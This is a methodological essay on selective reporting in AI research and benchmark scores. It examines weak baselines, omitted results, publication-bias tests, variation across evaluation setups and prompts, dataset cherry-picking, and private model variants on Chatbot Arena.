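Researchers who study search engines had found weak baselines long before. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected about a decade of published results on standard test collections. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant. If each had improved on the best existing system, scores should have climbed over the years, but they showed little sign of doing so. Many baselines were worse than the median system from the evaluation campaigns that had created the collections.

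Armstrong and colleagues proposed regular comparisons over time and set up an online database of results to support them. But ten years later Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, again found no upward trend in published scores on one of these collections, and the best score was a decade old. When they added five recent neural models to a strong baseline, only one improved it significantly. Jimmy Lin, a co-author, soon accepted that newer models based on the pretrained language model BERT had brought real gains, so the earlier stagnation was a poor guide to whether the next method would work.

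In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) gathered results from 81 papers on pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its parameters. The papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and network, and more than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method. Blalock and colleagues concluded that the published scores were too scattered to show how far the field had advanced, and released ShrinkBench, a software package for testing pruning methods under the same conditions.

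*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), the largest recent collection, compiles 2,507 comparisons between AI and other methods from 268 papers across 27 scientific disciplines. AI performed worse in about a third of the comparisons, and in 19% it was both worse and more expensive. Unfavourable results for AI are therefore not rare in print. However, in many of these comparisons the researchers may not have proposed the AI method themselves, which would have given them less reason to hide a poor result.

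The comparisons with scientific computing, which includes conventional fluid solvers, look more like McGreivy and Hakim's sample. AI used fewer computing resources in 86% of them, by a factor of about 614 on average where the papers gave numbers. Manso and colleagues used the published comparisons without rerunning the baselines, so this average may include many speed-ups that would shrink against a better solver. They also kept only papers that reported both performance and some indication of the computing resources used. Of the 880 papers that passed their first screening, 612 were not in the final dataset.

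### Results that papers leave out

McGreivy and Hakim used a natural experiment to test for outcome reporting bias more directly. They needed two groups of papers with similar aims, one whose authors knew their method was faster than conventional solvers and one whose authors knew it was slower. If the result did not affect what authors chose to report, both groups should mention speed about equally often.

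The first group was the 76 articles that claimed a win. The second was a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equations themselves. These networks are widely known to be slow, often taking hours or days where a conventional solver needs minutes at most. All 60 articles used a conventional solver to generate reference data, so their authors must have seen how fast it was. McGreivy and Hakim also note that most of the articles describe attempts to make the networks faster, so speed clearly mattered to their authors.

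| | Claimed wins (76 articles) | Known losses (60 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed comparison in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
| Speed comparison anywhere in the article | 76 (100%, by selection) | 7 (12%) |

The gap is very large, but the design exaggerates it. McGreivy and Hakim included the 76 articles only because they compared speed, while the 60 did not have to meet this condition. Among articles that did compare speed, the two groups look similar, with 61 of the 76 putting the comparison in the abstract and 5 of the 7 from the group of 60 doing so.

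A fairer first group would include articles on the same kinds of network that measured accuracy but never mentioned speed. McGreivy and Hakim excluded such articles and do not say how many there were. It would take about 650 of them to bring the rate down from 80% to 8%. That seems like a lot for this field, so some of the gap is probably real, but its size is unknown. Some authors may also have left out the comparison because they assumed readers already knew the networks were slow.

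A review of another field found a similar pattern and avoided this selection problem by including papers whether or not they reported how much computation their methods used. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,289 papers on routing, which means deciding which part of a network, which model or which software agent should handle an input. Some methods choose one or a few components, and others blend the outputs of several, which usually takes more computation. The amount of computation was missing from 47% of papers on blending, compared with 19% of papers on choosing.

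This omission changes the comparison considerably. Among papers that report computing costs, 43% of those on blending claim a reduction, not far below the 53% for choosing. Among all papers, including those that don't report them, the figures are 22% for blending and 43% for choosing. Researchers who work on blending may care more about quality than cost, but a reader who sees only the reported results will still get too favourable an impression.

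Mai and colleagues could not use funnel plots or related tests, because the papers had too little in common to yield comparable effect sizes. Only a quarter of the papers with experiments reported repeated runs or a measure of uncertainty. Mai and colleagues instead compared preprints with papers from a named journal or conference. Among the journal and conference papers, 78.8% reported better quality than their baseline, compared with 73.5% of preprints. After adjustment for year and type of routing, the odds of reporting better quality were 1.33 times as high for journal and conference papers as for preprints (95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). They found no such difference for computing cost or speed.

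We would expect this if reviewers favoured gains in quality, but reviewers may also be good at picking methods that work. The comparison also covers only the step from preprint to publication, so if a team abandons a method and never writes it up, the result is missing from both groups.

### Formal tests on language-model scores

The nearest examples of formal tests come from medicine, where researchers give existing language models exam questions or patient cases and report the percentage of correct answers. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) combined 36 such studies, with 63 results for models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average accuracy was 72%. Egger's regression showed no sign of asymmetry (p = 0.75), which Nouri and colleagues took as evidence against publication bias.

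The test could not have shown that, because most of the variation in accuracy has nothing to do with the size of the exam. GPT-4 averaged 81% and GPT-3.5 only 60%. The exams had between 95 and 2,700 questions, which gives standard errors of roughly 5 points for the smallest and 1 point for the largest. Suppose these standard errors have a standard deviation of about 1 point, and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with 63 independent results, the slope in Egger's regression would have a standard error of about 10/√63, or 1.3. Only a slope above about 2.5 would be statistically significant, although selection already counts as severe above 2 under the rule of thumb in the previous section.

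It is also unclear which results these researchers would want to hide. They did not develop the models, and a journal might be as interested in a chatbot that fails a medical exam as in one that passes. Developers who report scores for their own models have a much clearer preference for high ones.

Other medical reviews have the same weaknesses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* covers 28 studies of radiology cases and reports p = 0.92 for Egger's regression, again with very large differences between studies. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*, which covers machine-learning predictions in general, includes five such tests on different measures of accuracy. None was significant, but as the review notes, the tests have little power with fewer than ten studies.

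A significant result can be just as hard to interpret. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers effects on people rather than benchmark scores, reports a p-value of 0.018 from Egger's regression. The authors attributed this mainly to the small number of studies and the differences between them, and pointed to one small study with an unusually large effect. That explanation is reasonable, but differences between studies should then also make reviewers more cautious about a non-significant result.

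Only one study appears to have applied one of the standard corrections to ordinary language-model benchmarks. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, analysed how design decisions affect the scores of 92 openly available models. For each decision, such as how word order is encoded, they estimated the difference in each benchmark score, adjusting for model size and the amount of training data. They then used PET-PEESE to extrapolate these differences to a standard error of zero. The corrected effects were small, at most about 3.4 percentage points.

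Liu and colleagues took the scores from a single public leaderboard or ran the benchmarks themselves with the same settings. No developer could leave out a bad score, so the analysis did not test what developers choose to report. They say they cannot account for models that nobody trained or released. The correction also used only about six benchmarks per design decision, far too few to estimate a slope reliably.

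Another way to check reported scores is to rerun the models. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) reran six models that convert text into numerical representations, using about 40 prompts per task. They found that most models' reported scores were above the median. This check needs no assumptions about standard errors or publication bars, but it requires access to the models and enough computing power to rerun them.

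## What goes wrong when these tests are applied to AI benchmark scores?

The main problem is that models on the same benchmark usually answer the same questions, so there is little variation in test size. Solar forecasting tests last from one day to two years, so selective reporting can show up as better results from shorter tests. Benchmark scores also depend on the evaluation setup, which is everything besides the model that affects the result, such as the prompts, tools and grading. Differences between setups can be many times larger than the chance errors that the statistical tests for selective reporting rely on.

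### From solar variables to benchmark variables

The table lists the main variables in the two solar studies and the nearest equivalent for a benchmark score.

| Solar variable | Nearest benchmark counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set length in days | Number of questions | Nearly constant within a benchmark |
| Choice of test days | Choice of a subset of questions | Often undisclosed |
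| Forecast horizon | None; task difficulty comes closest | Difficulty has no common unit |
| Error metric | Scoring rule and number of attempts | Often no way to convert one into another |
| Reference forecast | None in general; a fixed older model would come closest | Someone has to run the older model on the same setup |
| Publication year | Release date of the model | Scores can change within months |
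| Type of model | Developer and model family | Few developers, closely related models |
| Length of training data | Amount of training data and computing power | Developers often keep these secret |

Choosing a subset of the questions is the closest parallel to choosing test days. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, call it "silent subsetting" when a paper does not mention the subset or explain how it was chosen. Developers usually use subsets to save money. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 programming tasks, and running a benchmark of that kind with an elaborate agent costs thousands of dollars per model. An analyst who knew the size of every subset could check whether smaller subsets have higher scores, much as Nguyen and Müsgens did with test days, but developers who don't disclose a subset don't disclose its size either.

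Differences in the number of attempts are harder to correct than differences between solar error metrics. Anyone who knows a plant's capacity and average output can convert an error expressed as a percentage of one into a percentage of the other. But a model that solves 50% of tasks on the first attempt might have an even chance on every task, in which case it will solve 97% of them at least once in five attempts. Or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case five attempts still give 50%. We can't determine which case applies from the single-attempt score alone.

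AI benchmarks also lack an easily calculated equivalent of the reference forecast. A forecaster can calculate a persistence forecast for any site and period from past output, and its error falls when the weather is steady. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing gives 25% whether the questions are easy or hard, so subtracting it does not adjust for difficulty. A human baseline is better where one exists. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most benchmarks do not have a human baseline this detailed.

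Publication year is the easiest variable to apply to AI benchmark scores, but it is too coarse. Average solar forecast errors in the first database fell from 35% in 2007 to less than 8% in 2020. Language models improve much faster, so an analysis would need at least the month of release. It would also have to separate real improvement from the effect of leaked questions, because a newer model is more likely to have seen an old benchmark's questions during training.

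### Why precision hardly varies

The next table applies the formulas for the standard error and best-of-k selection to benchmarks of four sizes, assuming a true accuracy of 50% and ten independent tries.

| Questions | A benchmark of this size | Standard error | Expected gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME, one year of a mathematics competition | 9.1 points | 14.0 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 3.6 points | 5.5 points |
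| 500 | SWE-bench Verified, programming tasks | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 14,042 | MMLU, multiple-choice general knowledge | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

These tests are less promising here than in the solar example because the possible effect of selection varies only between benchmarks. Selection could raise scores by 14 points on the smallest benchmark and by less than 1 point on the largest. Within GPQA Diamond, everyone who reports a full result has used 198 questions. If every developer published the best of ten tries, all the scores on it would be too high by a similar amount, and a funnel plot would look no different.

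Comparing different benchmarks brings back the variation in precision, but benchmarks of different sizes also tend to differ in subject and difficulty. Multiple-choice questions take little work to write and grade, so a general-knowledge test can have thousands. A test in which an agent operates a computer needs a working environment for each task. OSWorld, a benchmark of this kind, has 369 tasks, and WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has 812.

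The slope from regressing scores on their standard errors can reflect differences in benchmark difficulty rather than selective reporting. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 40% on a hard benchmark of 198 questions and 85% on an easier one of 14,042, and its developer reports both results honestly. The standard errors are 3.5 and 0.3 points, so a line through the two results falls by 14 points for each extra point of standard error, whereas selective reporting would produce a positive slope. If the small benchmark were the easy one, the slope would be positive and would look like strong evidence of selection, even though the developer had reported both results honestly.

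Giving each benchmark its own intercept in the regression would remove the differences in difficulty, but it would also remove the differences in size, just as study intercepts would have absorbed the effect of data size in the electricity forecasts. An analyst could instead subtract the score expected from the AI model's other results, but that requires a separate statistical model of how benchmarks are related, whose errors could also vary with benchmark size.

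### Rerunning the same questions

The gains in the table are upper estimates of what luck can add if a developer reruns one model on the same questions. The usual standard error includes the chance of drawing an easy set of questions, but rerunning the model does not change the questions. If the model has a probability pᵢ of solving question i, and its answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score from run to run is

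√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

A question that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to this sum. Suppose that on a 198-question benchmark it always solves 40% of the questions, never solves another 40%, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its average score is 50%, but the standard deviation between runs is only 1.6 points, compared with a standard error of 3.6. Reporting the best of ten runs would raise the score by about 2.4 points, not the 5.5 implied by the standard error. The gain would reach 5.5 only if the model had an even chance on every question.

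This is consistent with *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which reports that scores can differ by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. Developers who average several runs before reporting a score reduce the variation further. However, the limit applies only to gains from luck. A developer who changes the prompt or the tools between tries changes the probabilities, and can gain more than the table shows.

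The distinction makes it hard to choose a standard error for a publication-bias test. The smaller one matters for this kind of selection because it describes how much a developer could gain by rerunning the model, while the larger one describes how well a score would generalise to new questions. Estimating the smaller one requires repeated runs of each question, but most published scores are a single number.

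### A standard error that depends on the score

Even when all scores are based on the same number of questions, their calculated standard errors differ, because the standard error of a percentage depends on the score. It is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. On a 198-question benchmark, it is 3.6 points for a score of 50% but 1.5 points for a score of 95%.

This can create a lopsided funnel plot without any selective reporting. Suppose five models have true accuracies of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on this benchmark, and their published scores match those accuracies exactly. The standard error rises from 2.1 points for the weakest model to 3.6 for the strongest. Egger's regression gives a slope of about 24, and under the rule of thumb from economics, any slope above 2 counts as severe selection.

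With accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the slope is about −24 instead. The better models now have more precise scores, which could hide real selection. So the same regression would tend to give false alarms on a hard new benchmark and false reassurance a year later, when most models score above 50%.

A common way to treat percentages is to convert them into log-odds, also called logits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

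On the logit scale, moving from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as moving from 50% to 55%, which makes sense because it halves the number of mistakes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a method using logits worked best for predicting missing benchmark scores. But logits do not solve the funnel problem, because the standard error still depends on the score, only in the opposite direction. The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(np(1−p)), which on 198 questions is 0.14 at 50% and 0.33 at 95%.

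The arcsine transformation removes the dependence of the standard error on the score. It replaces p with arcsin(√p), whose standard error is about 1/(2√n) except near the extremes, or 0.036 for 198 questions. This removes the false slope, but it also makes a true slope impossible to estimate, because every score on the benchmark now has the same standard error. Using the number of questions in place of the standard error has the same result. These corrections are worth making when an analysis combines several benchmarks, but they can't create differences in precision within one.

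Scores near 100% also cause problems. At exactly 100%, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so a meta-analysis that weights results by 1/s² would give that score infinite weight. The logit of 100% is also infinite. Analysts can avoid both problems by adding a small constant to the numbers of right and wrong answers, but the choice of constant affects the result.

Selective reporting also can't raise an accuracy score above 100%, so a model with a true accuracy of 98% can gain at most 2 points however many times its developer tries. As models improve, their scores crowd together below 100% and the distribution becomes lopsided. Selection models that assume a bell curve may then indicate missing results where there are none, or fail to detect real omissions.

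### One benchmark, several evaluation setups

Solar researchers use different error metrics, but those whose papers qualify for the database report which one they used. By contrast, two benchmark scores can share a model name and a benchmark name and still come from quite different tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, whose published MMLU scores include 63.7% and 48.8%.

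The difference of 14.9 points is more than 35 times the standard error of either score, so luck can't explain it. The two scores came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that presents the questions to a model and grades its answers. Even on a multiple-choice test, one harness may compare the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers.

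Both scores may be honest. Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records, along with details of how each arose. But anyone who treated them in a regression as two measurements of one quantity would have to explain a gap far larger than rerunning the model could produce.

ARC-AGI-3 shows the same problem with current models. The player has to work out the rules and goal of each game, so how much the model can remember from earlier moves matters a great deal. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

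In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
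| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the standard setup but by only about 3 points on the adapted one, where scores are already near the maximum. Subtracting a fixed number of points for the adapted setup would therefore fail even for a single model. It would also fail across models, because the gap between setups varies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on the adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one, a gap of nearly 48 points, compared with about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

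The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the earlier model, gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. That is the highest of the twelve results in the table, but it is not clearly cherry-picking. OpenAI had already made a case for the adapted setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled GPT-5.6's score. Developers who build products on these models can use the same settings. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups and argues that they serve different purposes. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, and the adapted one measures how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it.

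Readers still need to know which setup produced each score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a different setup, so comparing the two scores would wrongly put Astra ahead on the standard one.

Published papers often omit the details needed to settle such questions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, for nominally the same model, that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code but could not decide which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps), and the benchmark's maintainers had since changed the version label on the official scaffold.

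Moghadasi and Ghaderi then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 for how fully they disclosed their tests. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment by a reference that could not later be changed. The averages are only a rough guide, because one auditor did the scoring and the audit covered papers that introduced benchmarks rather than developers' announcements. The ten-point disagreement is still large, at more than four times the standard error of a 500-task benchmark.

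### Selection that does not fade with precision

Differences between setups add noise and also let a developer select among results in a way that the standard corrections cannot undo. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness can shift a score by more than 5 points. For example, if reasonable setups give scores with a standard deviation of 5 points around a true average of 50%, a developer could try ten setups and publish only the best result.

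| Questions | Gain from chance alone | Gain from chance and setups |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.0 points | 16.0 points |
| 198 | 5.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 500 | 3.4 points | 8.4 points |
| 14,042 | 0.6 points | 7.7 points |

Both columns use the earlier upper estimates of chance error. On the largest benchmark, nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of setup, and adding questions would not reduce it. PET's extrapolation to a standard error of zero would leave more than 7 points of inflation in the "corrected" score. PET assumes that the bias from selection shrinks as precision increases, which is reasonable for a drug trial with a fixed protocol but not for a benchmark that developers can run in many ways.

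Solar forecasting has a milder version of this problem. Forecasters can choose a flattering metric or a weak reference forecast no matter how long the test is. But a longer test reduces the benefit of choosing favorable days, so at least one form of selection makes reported errors rise with test length.

### Missing uncertainty and related models

Most of the tests need a standard error for every result, but developers often publish only the score. Batzner and colleagues' format for sharing evaluation results makes the fields for standard errors and confidence intervals optional, because a stricter format would exclude many existing results. An analyst can approximate the standard error from the pass rate and the number of questions, but this needs adjusting when the score is an average of several attempts. It does not work when the developer has used an undisclosed subset of the questions,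 or for ARC-AGI-3, whose score depends on both whether a model finishes and how efficiently it plays.

The results also come from few independent sources. A handful of developers produce most of the leading models, and successive versions share training methods, data and sometimes parts of the model itself. Developers decide which scores to report, so twenty models from one company are evidence only of how that company reports its scores.

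The correction used for repeated entries from one solar paper can be large when applied to models from one developer. Suppose a database contains 84 models, seven from each of 12 developers, and the unexplained parts of their scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each developer. For a predictor that is the same for all of a developer's models, the standard error would have to be √(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2 times as large as if the scores were independent. The usual methods for estimating such corrections also become unreliable with only 12 groups.

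Adding more benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because a model's scores tend to rise and fall together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks. A model that does well on competition mathematics, for example, tends to do well on programming too. Forty scores from one release are far from forty independent observations. If an analysis underestimates how capable the model is, most of the model's scores will look too high, as they would if the developer had inflated them all.

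Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that providers can also silently switch the model behind a public name. Two teams that run a benchmark months apart and correctly report the same name may therefore have tested different models.

### Could the previous record serve as a threshold?

The caliper test and step selection models can work without varying standard errors, but they need a known threshold, which in medicine is statistical significance. For a benchmark score, the natural significance test would be against random guessing. Almost every modern model passes that test easily, so no developer would withhold a score for failing it. Even LLaMA 65B's 63.7% on MMLU is about 95 standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing.

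The previous best score is a more plausible threshold. Developers like to announce that a model is state of the art, and a score just above the record supports that claim better than one just below it. An analyst could subtract the previous best score from each new score and look for a shortage of differences just below zero.

By a rough calculation, about 430 test results could be enough to detect selective reporting. Suppose new flagship models score 3 points above the record on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Without selection, about 7.0% of the scores would beat the record by less than a point and 6.2% would miss it by less than a point, so the two counts should be nearly equal. If developers withheld half of the results below the record, 430 tests would produce about 30 published scores just above it and 13 just below. Chance alone would rarely cause such an uneven split.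 Large releases now report 40 or more benchmarks, so eleven of them could supply enough scores.

In practice the sample would be smaller, because each score needs an earlier record from the same setup. For example, whether GPT-6.2 Astra beat the record on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which setup we count. It scored 100% on the adapted version, above its predecessor's 99.9%, but its 70.3% on the standard version was below Claude Fable 5.2's score. A competitor may also break the record after a developer has decided what to publish but before the announcement appears.

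Developers also have good reasons to publish scores below the record, because a smaller or cheaper model can be attractive without being the best. Mowshowitz observes that in most of OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2, the highest scores were similar to those of Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. He also calls the graphs "somewhat selected", though readers could click through to the rest of the results. This kind of selection affects which results are prominent, and a count of published scores would not detect it.

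An excess of scores just above the record would not prove selective reporting either. A company might keep improving a model until it beats the leading competitor and then release it. Scores would then bunch just above the record even if the company published every benchmark result for the finished model. If it used the same benchmark to decide when to stop, luck would probably inflate the final score somewhat, but the improvement could still be mostly real.

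A developer's own previous model may be a better threshold in some cases, because customers will notice if a new version scores lower, and the developer is more likely to have run both on the same setup. Bunching would still be a problem, since companies try to avoid releasing a worse model, but the comparison would depend less on what competitors did. The cleanest thresholds would come from benchmarks whose organisers run every model themselves on one setup, though developers also have the least control over what appears on those benchmarks.

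## How much can the choice of datasets, prompts and model variants raise a score?

Any of these choices can change which model looks best. Outsiders can measure the effect of datasets and prompts by running the model under all the choices its developer could reasonably have made and seeing where the published score falls among the results. This works even if every test has the same number of questions. Private variants of a model are harder to study, because usually only the developer and the benchmark's operator have the scores.

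### The rank of a published score

Suppose an outsider reruns a model with 40 reasonable prompts, and the published score is higher than 30 of the 40 results. Its rank is 30/40, or 0.75. One such rank is weak evidence of selective reporting, since a developer who picked a prompt blindly would reach 0.75 or more about a quarter of the time. But over many published scores, blind choices should give an average rank of about 0.5.

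If developers each try k prompts and publish the best result, the probability that its rank is below u is u^k. The average rank therefore rises to k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for two tries, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. An average rank of r suggests about r/(1 − r) tries per score.

All the reruns use the same questions, so the benchmark's difficulty cancels out. The weak point is the list of reasonable choices, because adding clumsy prompts to it raises the rank of any sensible prompt, however the developer chose it.

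### Four datasets out of thirteen

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared seven classical and six deep-learning methods for predicting the next values in a series, such as tourist numbers or road traffic. They used thirteen public datasets according to the text, although the table describing them has fourteen rows.

For each method and dataset, Roque and colleagues calculated the symmetric mean absolute percentage error,

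SMAPE = (100%/n) × Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / ((|ŷᵢ| + |yᵢ|)/2),

where yᵢ is the actual value, ŷᵢ the forecast and n the number of forecasts. They then ranked the thirteen methods on subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets that suited each method best. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets, and thirteen datasets allow 715 different sets of four.

| Datasets reported | Possible sets | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
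|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 715 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| 6 | 1,716 | about 4 of 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) |

I inferred the "about 4" from Roque and colleagues' statement that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, which would fit a drop from seven methods to four. Requiring six datasets makes it no harder to arrange a place in the top three than requiring four.

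Choosing which datasets to report helps erratic methods most. The neural networks Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. A researcher could present Informer as the best method on up to five datasets, and TCN on up to six. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, shared the best median rank and was much more consistent, but consistency helps little when a researcher can leave out bad results.

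These percentages show what a researcher could do by choosing datasets after seeing all the results, not what authors did. Selection has limits here, since seven of the thirteen methods could not come first on any set of four datasets. If all the methods were equally good and their ranks were random, most would come first on at least one set. Some choices of datasets are also legitimate. Croston's method, one of the classical ones, is meant for products that sell only occasionally, so it makes sense to test it on data of that kind.

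To test a real paper, one would count how many of the 715 sets rank its method at least as high as the four datasets it used. If the method comes first on only five sets and the paper reported one of those, a random choice would pick one of the five 0.7% of the time.

### A useless method with twenty wins

*The UCR Time Series Archive* describes a deliberately useless method, discarding the first quarter of every series, for which the effect of choosing datasets can be calculated in full. On the twenty datasets chosen for display, the method lowers the error rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. It lowers the error rate by at least one point on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. On a set of medical images, it raises the error rate by 23 points.

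A random choice of twenty datasets would contain four or five wins on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The twenty shown contain all 19 wins, plus one improvement of 0.8 points that is too small to count as one. A choice made without seeing the results would not plausibly produce that list. Anyone with the archive can check this by running a very simple method on 65 more datasets.

The archive's maintainers also tried to prevent selection. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access had to promise informally to test on every dataset, but some then published results for only a few. The maintainers praise one team for explaining that it used only 17 datasets, those with relatively few cases, because its algorithm was slow. Stating the reason helps readers because they can check whether the rule picks out those 17 datasets, and the rule does not depend on the results.

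### Forty prompts per task

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran a similar check on prompts. The embedding models they tested can take a short instruction before each text, and the public benchmark MTEB lets developers supply their own. They ran six fairly small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters each, on 11 English tasks that included finding documents, classifying reviews, grouping articles by topic and rating how similar two sentences are.

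Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per task. After removing near-duplicates, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had 38 to 45 prompts per task, averaging about eight words each. One of them read 100 of the prompts and judged all acceptable. They also wrote ten prompts per task themselves for three of the models, and in most cases the scores had a similar distribution to those from the model-written prompts.

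In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's results, the standard deviation across prompts on a typical task was 2% to 6% of the average score, depending on the model. If the average is 80%, that is 1.6 to 4.8 points, and the best of ten prompts would score about 2.5 to 7.4 points above the average. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen put the possible gain from trying a small set of prompts at up to 10 points, but they do not give an average for how far most models' published scores were above the median.

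In a few cases the prompt matters far more than that. On a task of finding arguments about controversial questions, the smallest of the three BGE models scored 0.576 with its default prompt and 0.009 with the worst alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A developer who picks the best prompts for one model while its rivals keep their defaults gains less in the rankings than one might expect from these numbers. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say that the largest BGE model would rise from fifth place to third. But when they repeated the ranking on resampled tasks and prompts, its average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90. The smallest BGE model gained more, from 5.6 to 4.2, and the two leading models kept their places.

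Any of the six models can take first place if its rivals also get their worst prompts. Nobody has that much control over a public leaderboard, where each developer sets only its own prompt. But a developer who runs competitors' models for its own paper or announcement chooses the prompts for all of them.

### Lucky prompt or intended prompt?

A developer could reply that the published prompt is the one the model was designed for, so other prompts are the wrong way to use it. The default prompts give this reply some support. All three BGE models use one instruction, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", on all 11 tasks. Nobody chose it to raise the models' scores at judging the sentiment of tweets, where it gave two of the three their worst score, 0.417, while the best prompt for one of them reached 0.518. The other three models come from different developers but share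 the wording of most of their prompts, so each developer is unlikely to have tuned that wording to its own model.

On two of the sentence-similarity tasks, the default was the best prompt for all six models. A default picked at random from a list of about 45 would come first about once in 45 times, so chance cannot explain twelve out of twelve. Selection does not explain it well either, because the BGE instruction is about searching for passages and still beat more than 40 prompts written specifically for rating similarity. More likely, the new prompts suited those two tasks badly, in which case almost any plain default would have ranked high.

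The study is therefore weak evidence that developers select prompts by their results. It is better evidence that users who write their own prompts will often get lower scores than the published ones.

Testing the prompts on new questions would help to separate the two explanations. A prompt's lead should shrink if it won partly by luck on the old questions, but remain if the developer trained the model with that prompt. The developer could also settle the matter by publishing all the prompts it tried.

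### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders cannot rerun a variant that its developer never released. To find out how many variants companies were testing on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 of its head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 64 private models from ten organisations, none of them academic laboratories. Meta had 27, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images, and Google had ten. Singh and colleagues report that after the 27 private tests, one Meta model appeared publicly in second place.

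Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two ratings. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000.

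Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of how much a company gains by publishing only its best variant. In a summary, they put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but in the main text and the appendix they put it at about 50 points for twenty. Both figures come from simulations. Arena objected in its reply that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

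The two sides were calculating different things. Arena simulated identical variants, so the only gain was from luck. For that case, the formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points, which is somewhat too high because the formula is an approximation. The exact value for a bell curve is about 14, close to Arena's figure. The 50-point figure assumes that the variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, argues that the gain from real differences is not a problem, because a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model.

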